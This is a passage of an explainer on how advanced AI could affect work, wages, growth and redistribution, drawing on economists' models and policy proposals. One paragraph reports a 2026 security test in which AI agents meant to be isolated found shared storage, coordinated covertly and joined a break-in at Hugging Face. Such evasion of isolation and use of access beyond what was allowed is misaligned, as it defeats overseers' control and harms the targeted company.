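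Governments could also provide jobs that the economy doesn't strictly need. Around 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, with short hours and good pay. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, but it isn't clear whether they enjoy the work itself or just the pay and hours. During the Great Depression, the US Civilian Conservation Corps put unemployed young men to work outdoors, and participants lived about a year longer as a result. But the country wanted the trees they planted and had no machines to plant them. If a robot could have done the job in an afternoon, the work might have felt like a pastime they hadn't chosen.

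### Planning for people who want different things

Stephen Cave (2026), who directs a research center on AI at Cambridge, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that people need visions of a good future and that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to propose a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope. The essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute website, which was started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind and presents its essays as the authors' own views.

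The history of utopias is a reason for humility. People in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) work only six hours a day, but they also keep slaves and need permission to travel. Readers today tend to like the short working day but little else about the society.

The research on work also supports it, because the same change helps some people and hurts others. A warehouse worker might gain a sense of purpose after she stopped working, while a nurse who loved her job might never get over losing it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend a range of options, including volunteering, civic roles and state-provided jobs, so that people can choose what suits them.

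But uncertainty about where the transition leads can become an excuse for not preparing. *Myth* (2026), by RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, warns that a crisis of purpose could follow even if everyone got a fair share of the wealth, and that societies can't leave the problem to the last minute. Clubs, civic roles and new sources of respect take years to build. Keynes expected people to learn to live with leisure gradually, over a century, but in a rapid transition the family's children might have only as many years as they spend in school.

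## The view that no rapid transition is coming

Some people expect AI to become very capable but still take decades to change how most people live and work. If they are right, both optimists and pessimists have overestimated how fast change will come. No single decade would bring cures for most diseases or wipe out most wages. Governments, unions and schools would have time to respond, as they did with electricity.

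Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. The essay combines a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. The description is now the easiest part to dispute, because AI has helped settle a 90-year-old problem in mathematics, which is unusual for an ordinary tool. But a proof is weak evidence about the prediction, which concerns what happens after such breakthroughs.

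Fisher and Severini explain that other skeptics question whether intelligence is possible outside biology. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about pace doesn't depend on that doubt, so it is harder to refute by pointing to a new AI model.

### Why each stage takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. Most of the economic benefit comes in the last stage. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates this with programming. Large language models were the invention and AI code editors the product. Early adopters use the editors to make simple apps, and full adaptation would mean extreme personalization.

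Products lag behind methods partly because a system that is usually right may be useless where mistakes are serious. One of the essay's examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam scores for a similar reason, since passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work.

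Adoption can take longer still. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

The claims processor's employer could face similar delays. Even if a model can already judge a claim as well as she can, the insurer still has to connect it to a database from the 1990s, settle who pays when it wrongly rejects a claim, and satisfy the regulator. A model that scores higher on tests next year wouldn't speed up this work much.

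The number of users can overstate how much people use AI at work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey which found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Use is presumably much heavier now, but trying a tool is still very different from reorganizing a business around it.

The main weakness of the historical comparison is that AI can help with its own installation, which an electric motor couldn't. It can write the software that connects it to the old database, draft the regulatory filing and train the staff. A new insurer could also start with AI and have no old department to reorganize. So the speed of the transition depends largely on how much of the delay comes from work that AI can do, and how much from laws, lawsuits and cautious customers. If the law let an AI-run competitor sell the same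 policy at half the price, the claims processor could lose her job even if her employer never adopted AI.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

They still hold the main thesis. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said it was strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, because one product shouldn't change anyone's view of the next few decades very much. That standard is reasonable, and it also applies to critics who think an impressive new model refutes the thesis.

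They have conceded more about the longer run. Late in 2025 they wrote an article for the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. Much of the remaining dispute is about when strong AGI will arrive.

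*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as allowing for gradual progress, over the next few decades, to AI that could replace people in much of what they do. The post argues that, if so, "normal" is the wrong word, which seems fair. On this reading, the claims processor might escape the problems of lost wages and lost power, but her children might still face them.

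A 2026 critique on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes several of the essay's predictions but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labor market in 2035. Its author suspects that the essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, put a number on slow change in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work:

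1. About 20 percent of work, measured by its value, consists of tasks that AI could do or speed up.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work.
3. AI would cut the labor cost of the affected tasks by 27 percent on average.
4. Labor makes up a little over half of what those tasks cost, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4 percent.
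5. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent.

This figure is the gain over the whole decade in total factor productivity, meaning output from the same quantity of labor and equipment. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53 percent because the available experiments had mostly tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

All three percentages he started from now look too low. The 20 percent came from 2023 judgments about what language models could help with, and the 27 percent from studies in which AI assistants helped people write documents and answer customers. Agents in 2026 can finish some several-hour tasks on their own, so AI can affect more tasks and save more on each. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to build a separate system for each job. A single general model can do thousands of office tasks with much less setup.

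If the three figures are really 50, 60 and 60 percent, the gain over the decade rises to 9.6 percent, more than 14 times Acemoglu's figure. That is a little under 1 percent a year, which would be very good but well short of explosive growth.

This formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI did every task and labor costs fell to zero, the gain would still be only about 54 percent, because Acemoglu was estimating how much more cheaply companies could do what they already do. He left out new scientific discoveries, which he thought unlikely to have large effects within ten years. His estimate is a good reply to someone who expects chatbots in offices to transform the economy, but Amodei's case depends on discoveries, so it is a much weaker reply to him.

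### Capable agents that work badly together

Even an AI that beats most people at most tasks might change the economy less than expected, because businesses compete as teams. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, build an economic model of this idea in *Organizing Intelligence*. They also presented the research in an essay, *The Economics of Intelligence*.

They distinguish *competence*, or how well an agent does a task, from *coordination*, or how well it works with others. In their main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Every product needs both skills, so each person is limited by their weaker skill and has an overall competence of only 1.8 when working alone. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and has an overall competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent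 than either person working alone, but much less competent than the team.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. A bigger firm can divide the work more finely, but its members spend more time in meetings and misunderstand each other more often. In the example, the size that gives the most output per member is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score. At 0.75, the score of the coders and writers, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c is above 1, every additional member raises output per member, so a large enough market would end up with one giant firm. Higher competence makes a firm of any size more productive but doesn't change the best size.

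Human organizations have never escaped this limit, because people have limited attention and their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI could in principle share everything they know and pursue a common goal, but so far they don't do this well. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, partly because they lost context and worked at cross-purposes. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who credits coordination between agents with less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs.

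Their most striking example is ambiguous. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and exchanged 70,000 messages through it. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a failure of organization, since the agents weren't doing what they had been told. But it is also some evidence that agents can coordinate rather well once they have a way to communicate.

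Slow change in the structure of the economy wouldn't necessarily protect workers. In the model, adding an AI with average human competence and coordination leaves everyone employed, but the coders and writers lose 30 percent of their wages because their skills become less scarce. If the AI's competence rises above every human's and its coordination stays the same, AI firms get no bigger, but those wages fall to about 90 percent below their original level. In a Substack note, Imas says he expects AI to affect wages before employment.

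Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In another version of the example, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, well short of 1. At that point, firms made up only of AI can produce more cheaply than firms made up only of people, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. If real economies behave like this, a few calm years would be poor evidence that the next few will be calm.

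Imas and colleagues describe these as scenarios, not forecasts. Their model economy has only 14 people, and they admit the output formula is a little "ad hoc". Whether AI will ever score above 1 is an open empirical question.

### Fast progress inside AI companies

The best evidence for a rapid transition comes from the companies that build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) adds that the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

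Some of that rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Success rates also ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

An AI agent with a 46 percent success rate is much more useful for helping a human researcher than for replacing one. If a project has ten steps and the agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each, it will complete all ten without help less than once in 2,000 attempts. But a person who steps in whenever it fails can still leave almost half of the steps to the agent. In a September post, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene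 at least once, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. But METR had no comparison group, and, as The Rundown AI notes, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

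AI could also speed up research without being able to do all of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Progress has also become more expensive. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes Seb Krier's chart of gains on an index that METR tracks. Each billion dollars of AI spending bought 6.58 points in 2024 but only 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026. If spending stopped growing, progress might slow considerably.

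In AI research, unusually, the same company invents the method, builds the tool and uses it almost immediately, which removes most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. So although the figures are good evidence that invention could speed up, they are poor evidence of how soon an insurer will change. The same EconoTimes article cites an estimate by Ben Jones and coauthors that if AI did all research work requiring no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology.

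### Slower change in the wider economy

Outside the AI companies, change is much harder to see. In his Substack note, Imas calls the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged". Imas and colleagues report no big effects so far on employment or market structure. They do describe leaner startups, flatter management and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. They think AI has changed so little because it still coordinates poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect little change so far, because companies take years to reorganize, so we can't tell from the lack of change which explanation is right.

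If AI doubled the hourly output of one typical worker in twenty, economy-wide output per hour would rise by about 5 percent. An effect that large within a year would be hard to miss, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. Nobody knows what growth would have been without AI, and companies may be slowly reorganizing now and benefiting later, as factory owners did with electric motors. The economist Jason Furman sees early signs of a small productivity gain from AI but thinks the evidence is debatable, according to EconoTimes. He is surer that the AI building boom and rising stock prices have supported demand. Both could support demand even if AI made nobody more productive, so strong growth during the boom is weak evidence of a rapid transition.

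A large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in what reaches customers. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Presumably programmers were writing code faster than their colleagues could review it and decide how to use it. The downloads are a worse sign for optimists, since they suggest that people didn't want much of the additional software. However, downloads don't measure improvements to existing programs or software that companies wrote for their own use.

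Labor's share of US income is also hard to interpret. It was falling long before chatbots existed, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was moving income from workers to owners. Higher profits can lower it even if nobody's pay falls.

Capability and adoption could keep moving at different speeds for years, but the next few years of data should narrow the dispute. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. That would be easy to tell apart from their extreme scenario, in which the economy is growing by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median answers in their survey of US adults imply something in between, with AI raising GDP by 8 percent and cutting cognitive employment by 4 percent by 2030. A change of that size would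 be much harder to recognize while it was happening.

If output per hour grew by about 4 percent a year for a decade, that would point more clearly to a rapid transition. The cutoff is rough, but output per hour has not grown that fast over any decade since the Second World War.

| Measure | Evidence for a rapid transition | Evidence for slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | Grows by more than 4 percent a year for several years | Stays near its postwar average of about 2 percent a year until 2030, although AI keeps improving |
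| Research by AI agents | Agents finish most projects of a week or more unaided | Success rates stop rising when researchers keep the set of tasks fixed |
| Teams of AI agents | Output per agent rises as teams grow into the thousands | Adding agents keeps lowering output per agent |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Falls, even for people who keep their jobs | Keeps pace with pay elsewhere |

The table omits unemployment because a low rate fits both views. The claims processor could keep her job through several years of falling pay and then lose it within months if a company run by AI undercut her employer.

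## Whether the gains would be shared

An economy that grows by 15 percent a year for 20 years becomes about 16 times as large. If its government took 5 percent of output and divided it equally, each person would get 80 percent of today's average income (16 × 0.05 = 0.8), assuming a constant population. In the United States, where output is around $90,000 per person, that is about $72,000 a year for every adult and child. Most rich countries already collect at least a quarter of output in taxes, so 5 percent would be small by comparison. Many optimists therefore think a small tax could prevent poverty once AI is abundant.

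The result depends heavily on growth. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI raises GDP by 32 percent by 2030, a 5 percent share of output would give each person less than 7 percent of the average income without AI. To pay each person 80 percent of that income, a government would have to take about 60 percent of output. If the claims processor loses her job in the third year of the boom, she will need support long before tax revenue reaches its level in the twentieth year.

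### What a small transfer leaves out

After 20 years of such growth, someone living only on the payment would have 5 percent of the average income, like someone living on $4,500 a year in the United States today. That gap would hardly matter for food, medicine and anything else that machines can make in any quantity, but it would matter a lot for things machines can't multiply. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists land, energy, minerals, human attention and positional goods, which people value because others don't have them. If the price of a house by the sea rose 16-fold along with incomes, the family would be as far from affording it as someone with $4,500 a year is now.

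They could still live well somewhere less popular. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so land in general isn't about to run out. But the family may want to live near the grandmother, who may not want to move.

The payment also lasts only as long as someone keeps funding it. The policy writer Matt Bruenig argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) that governments already know how to support people without jobs. Most Americans, including children, retirees and full-time caregivers, don't have a job at any given time. He is probably right about the administration, since a government that can send out pensions can send out a basic income. But workers pay much of the tax that funds those pensions.

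### British wages in the industrial revolution

Growth can also start long before most people benefit from it. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. The pause lasted 60 years, long enough to span a person's whole working life. Real wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

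Historians disagree about these figures because records of what workers earned and bought are patchy. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein used new data on pay and prices, allowed for unemployment and family size, and found that the average working-class family's living standard improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen's figures are close to Feinstein's. Gregory Clark, who uses a different price index, finds considerably faster growth.

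The cause of the pause in wage growth matters more for AI than the exact figures. Allen thinks the new machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose first and wages followed once owners had reinvested enough. Others blame population growth and the wars with France, which made food expensive. If they are right, the pause is weaker evidence about how new technology affects wages.

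Allen's explanation is the more worrying one here. Capital accumulation ended the pause in wage growth because people still had to run the machines, which they wouldn't under full automation. With abundant AI, workers might therefore have to rely on politics alone. Political reform can't have been the only cause of the earlier recovery, since wages began to catch up in the 1840s, decades before most working men could vote.

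### Which policies still work when owners receive almost everything

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. If labor receives 60 percent of national income, a 20 percent tax on wages raises 12 percent of national income. If labor's share falls to 5 percent, the same tax raises 1 percent. A *universal basic income* (a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions) funded by a wage tax would therefore run short of money just when people needed it most. By then, a tax of less than 13 percent on capital income would raise the same 12 percent of national income that the wage tax once did.

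Growiec and colleagues compare the main alternatives both when people still have to do some essential tasks and when AI can do them all. Every tax in the table pays for a basic income. *Universal basic capital* instead gives everyone part ownership of productive assets.

| Policy | Effect on income inequality in the long run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Fails if people can sell their shares |
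| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad or hide its value |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Lower | Needs close monitoring |
| Tax on land or energy | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower | Misses income that owners reinvest |
| Tax on the use of AI models | Unchanged | AI software's share of income shrinks toward zero |

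The ranking is the same in both cases, which makes it more useful to a government that can't tell how far automation will go.

A tax on AI use, often called a token tax after the small chunks of text that models process, could reduce inequality at first, because very few people own the leading AI companies. But the revenue would dwindle along with AI software's share of income, since software is much easier to copy than machines are to build. For the same reason, a family's basic capital would be safer in shares of the whole economy than in shares of AI developers alone.

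Land has a different advantage as a tax base, because nobody can move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. However, Trammell and Patel put the natural resource share of world income at no more than about 5 percent, and even a tax that took all of it would pay for only roughly the transfer in the opening calculation. A land tax could fund a decent minimum income after enormous growth, but it would do little to share the other 95 percent. It could do more if solar farms and data centers made land much scarcer.

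A consumption tax with a constant rate doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or later. Growiec and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who find that such taxes could be the main source of revenue while labor's share of income is still falling. The taxes become less effective later, because an owner who earns $100 million and spends $5 million pays tax only on the $5 million, and because AI systems might use a growing part of output to build more AI, which isn't consumption.

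In one proposal, governments would cap the total production of computers and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend". Such permits work much like a capital tax, except that companies pay before they build anything, which makes evasion harder.

A basic income also has to grow with the economy. A payment of $12,000 a year is about 13 percent of output per person in the United States today, but would be less than 1 percent after 16-fold growth. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for slower increases. Shares don't need such increases, because their value rises with the capital they represent.

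These policies share the gains without trying to slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that competing companies may automate so many jobs that even their own profits fall. Suppose each of ten companies can save $100 by automating a job, and each lost job reduces customers' spending by $150, spread evenly across all ten. A company that automates saves $100 and loses only $15 of sales from its own decision. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up $50 worse off.

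In the paper's model, neither a basic income nor a tax on capital income changes this. People get the basic income whether or not a particular company automates, and the tax takes the same fraction of profits either way. Retraining and giving workers shares help somewhat. Only a tax on automation, $135 per job in this example, makes each company pay for the sales that the others lose. But the argument depends on total spending falling. If the owners spent their savings on more robot factories, demand might not fall, and the automation tax would mostly delay progress.

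### Income or ownership

A monthly payment and a portfolio of shares can provide the same income, but one may be easier to take away than the other. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. A basic income gives little, because citizens can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares, so it can vote at shareholder meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives those rights directly to citizens.

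They also describe a deliberately extreme option, in which each citizen gets a switch that can shut down some valuable piece of equipment. This would restore something like the power to strike. They admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

People could buy shares with a basic income, so it isn't obvious that the government should hand them out. Trammell and Ho reply that many people would save too little, that large funds can get better returns, and that widespread ownership protects everyone, including people who own nothing, from a small group that controls the economy. The last reason seems the strongest, because no single family could add much to that protection by buying a few shares.

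One precedent for sharing the gains is Alaska's state fund, which was built on oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend since 1982. In 2016 oil revenue collapsed, and the governor vetoed about half the payment. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The dividend survived, which is encouraging, but residents couldn't stop one politician from halving it. He would have found that much harder if residents had owned the fund's shares themselves. But no form of ownership would protect them from a government that ignored both property law and elections.

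AI executives have begun to support plans to share the gains from AI. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Amodei as saying that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund a basic income. Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough, and he favors public wealth funds or giving people a share of computing power. Both men would presumably pay more tax under these plans, but no tax rate has been set, so their support commits them to little.

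### Capital flight and who really pays

Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that it would have to be global. People rarely emigrate to avoid a tax, but they can easily invest abroad.

Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of two countries. One raises its taxes, so she reinvests all her returns in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If it earns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Machines that wear out or become obsolete quickly would speed this up, because she wouldn't replace them in the high-tax country. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

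Governments can sanction today's tax havens at little cost because most havens have small economies. Under full automation, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined, and then nobody could punish it. Trammell and Patel have what they call a "tenuous" hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

A country can reduce the problem by taxing what companies sell within its borders instead of what they build there, because a company could then avoid the tax only by giving up its customers in that country. Growiec and colleagues mention a plan by M. B. Garman that would base companies' contributions to a basic capital fund on their domestic sales.

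Albrecht's more basic objection is that savers can avoid a capital tax by saving less, even if every country charges the same rate. People would then have fewer machines to work with, and wages would fall.

The earlier worked example, in which machines replace workers fairly easily (*t* = 0.5), shows how this could happen. Suppose people invest only if capital earns 33 percent a year, with 30 percentage points of that covering depreciation. If a tax takes a fifth of everything capital earns, they need just over 41 percent before tax. The capital stock ends up less than half as large, and wages are 16 percent lower. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be about 5 percent worse off than without the tax.

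The damage depends on the design of the tax and on how far automation has gone. If owners could deduct depreciation, as most tax systems allow, wages would fall by only about 2 percent, but the tax would raise less than a fifth as much revenue. If investors instead need a return of only 10 percent, the tax raises the return they need to 12.5 percent. In this example, capital earns more than 16 percent however much of it there is, so investors keep accumulating it, though more slowly than before, and the tax revenue eventually exceeds what workers lose in wages.

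Albrecht's warning therefore matters most during the transition, while people still have substantial wages to lose. This is a reason to tax consumption and land early on, and capital more heavily later. Trammell and Patel think limiting inequality is worth the slower growth that taxing capital would cause. They especially favor taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend but died before using, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

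The same dispute has reached American politics. In Freedom Frequency's *The Hidden Cost of a Federal Wealth Tax*, the economist John Cochrane criticizes a proposed 5 percent annual tax on billionaires' wealth, objecting that the revenue projections assume investment wouldn't change. The tax would take more than 60 percent of the return on a fortune that earns 8 percent a year, but only a tenth of the return on one that earns 50 percent in an AI boom.

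### Choosing before anyone knows how far automation will go

Growiec and colleagues judge policies by their effect on inequality in a model. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies more broadly in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They consider whether each policy would strengthen people's agency and democracy, protect their welfare, hold up across different scenarios, and be feasible to implement.

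The criteria can conflict. A global capital tax does well in a model of full automation, but no institution exists to collect it. Longer unemployment benefits are easy to introduce, but they mostly help people who will find another job. An evaluation like this can show these trade-offs, but people who care more about democracy than feasibility could still reasonably choose a different policy.

A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated multi-agent method to assess 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends a strategy built around a *negative income tax*, which tops up low earnings. Suppose the government pays $20,000 to people with no earnings and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $20,000 would get $10,000, and someone who earns $40,000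 would get nothing.

Such a policy would adjust automatically as jobs disappeared. If AI took only a few jobs, few people would need the full amount, and if nobody had a job, it would become a basic income. But the cost would rise as wages fell, so the government would need to move its taxes from wages to capital in time. Automation lets researchers compare many policies consistently, but the ranking depends on the criteria and on the assumptions the agents bring to them.

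### Countries without an AI industry

The opening calculation divides the gains within one country. If output in sub-Saharan Africa stayed at about $2,000 per person, 5 percent of it would give each person $100 a year.

Trammell and Patel write that for roughly the last 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries had plenty of labor that wasn't producing much, and they could make it far more productive by importing equipment and methods. In 2021 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI and automation could reverse the gains developing countries had made from world trade, because these technologies reduce the need for labor and natural resources, which those countries mainly sell. If machines can do all the work, a country with a twentieth of a rich country's capital per person would tend to stay about a twentieth as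 rich.

Some countries have natural resources to offer. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil. But even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5 percent of world income from them. Foreigners also already own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Taxes help less when the owners live abroad. A poor country could tax foreign companies' local sales, but its customers have little money to spend. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country might even fall as profits flowed abroad, because the richest people would live somewhere else. *The Abundance Paradox*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds that poorer countries risk becoming dependent on foreign AI providers. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek calls the challenge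 most severe for the global distribution of income.

Very cheap AI could still make people in poor countries much better off. A village without a doctor would benefit from a good AI doctor even if its country fell further behind the United States. A small share of a much larger US economy could also pay for a lot of aid. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income. If the US economy grew 16-fold and the country met that target, it could give around $1,700 a year to each of the two billion people who might then live in sub-Saharan Africa, not far below the region's present output per person. But the United States gave only about a third of that percentage even before it cut aid sharply in 2025, and voters who demand a share of AI's profits for themselves won't necessarily support sharing them with poor countries.

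### Whether governments would act

Redistribution should get easier in some ways. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn, partly to encourage them to work hard and start companies. Trammell and Patel point out that this reason disappears if AI does the work, and that people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The US elections of November 2026 offer some early evidence on whether the gains would be shared. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, after candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills that voters blame on data centers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local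 races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups that favored AI safety did well, and strong AI legislation became much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

The result gives some reason to doubt that AI companies can buy the political outcomes they want. It is much weaker evidence that Congress would share the gains. A politician can promise to protect children from chatbots without taxing capital. Most of the voters also still earned wages. A law that gave every citizen a lasting claim on companies' profits would be far better evidence.

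Timing may be a bigger obstacle to sharing the gains than opposition. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) summarizes 26 policy games that RAND, a US research organization, held with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could respond. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) work through several scenarios for the US federal budget and conclude that policies that work in all of them would be especially valuable.

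Governments could prepare by passing laws that take effect only if they are needed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches its proposals to the level of unemployment and includes expanded unemployment insurance and wider access to investment accounts. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research on such policies. But unemployment may be the wrong trigger, since pay can fall for years before people lose their jobs. A law that raised payments when labor's share of income fell would help the claims processor while she was still working.

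## Whether a fast transition is better than a slow one

A slower transition would give Congress more time to write such a law, and give researchers more time to make AI safe. It would also delay any cures that AI might find. About 170,000 people die every day, and the grandmother in the hypothetical family could die before anyone designs her drug.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out how long people should be willing to wait for superintelligence. He doesn't define the term precisely, but he has in mind AI that could cure all diseases and reverse aging. He weighs these benefits against the risk that misaligned AI would kill everyone.

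### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but he will probably die within months if he refuses the operation. Refusing to build superintelligence would not keep people safe in the way that refusing to play Russian roulette does, because everyone alive today will eventually die, with or without AI.

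His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If new medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

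(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The limit is much lower if the medicine is less impressive. If a successful launch added only 20 years, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the medicine. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the limit would still be 77 percent. But nine people in ten would be accepting a large risk of death and gaining no extra years.

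### How long to wait

People could also launch AI later, when researchers have made it safer. A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows the trade-off between safety and delay. It assumes that life after a successful launch would be so long that the years spent waiting hardly matter.

Let m be the share of people who die each year and r the rate at which research lowers the risk of a disastrous launch. If the risk is now p, another year of research lowers it by about r × p. But a share m of the population dies in that year, and a launch would have saved them with probability 1 − p. Waiting makes sense until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to

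m/(m + r)

Bostrom sets m at 2.5 percent, or one in 40. If r is 10 percent, people should launch when the risk reaches 20 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, another year of research lowers it by about 5 percentage points, while the loss from waiting is only 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the risk has fallen to 20 percent, which takes about 9 years, the gain and the loss from another year are both 2 points.

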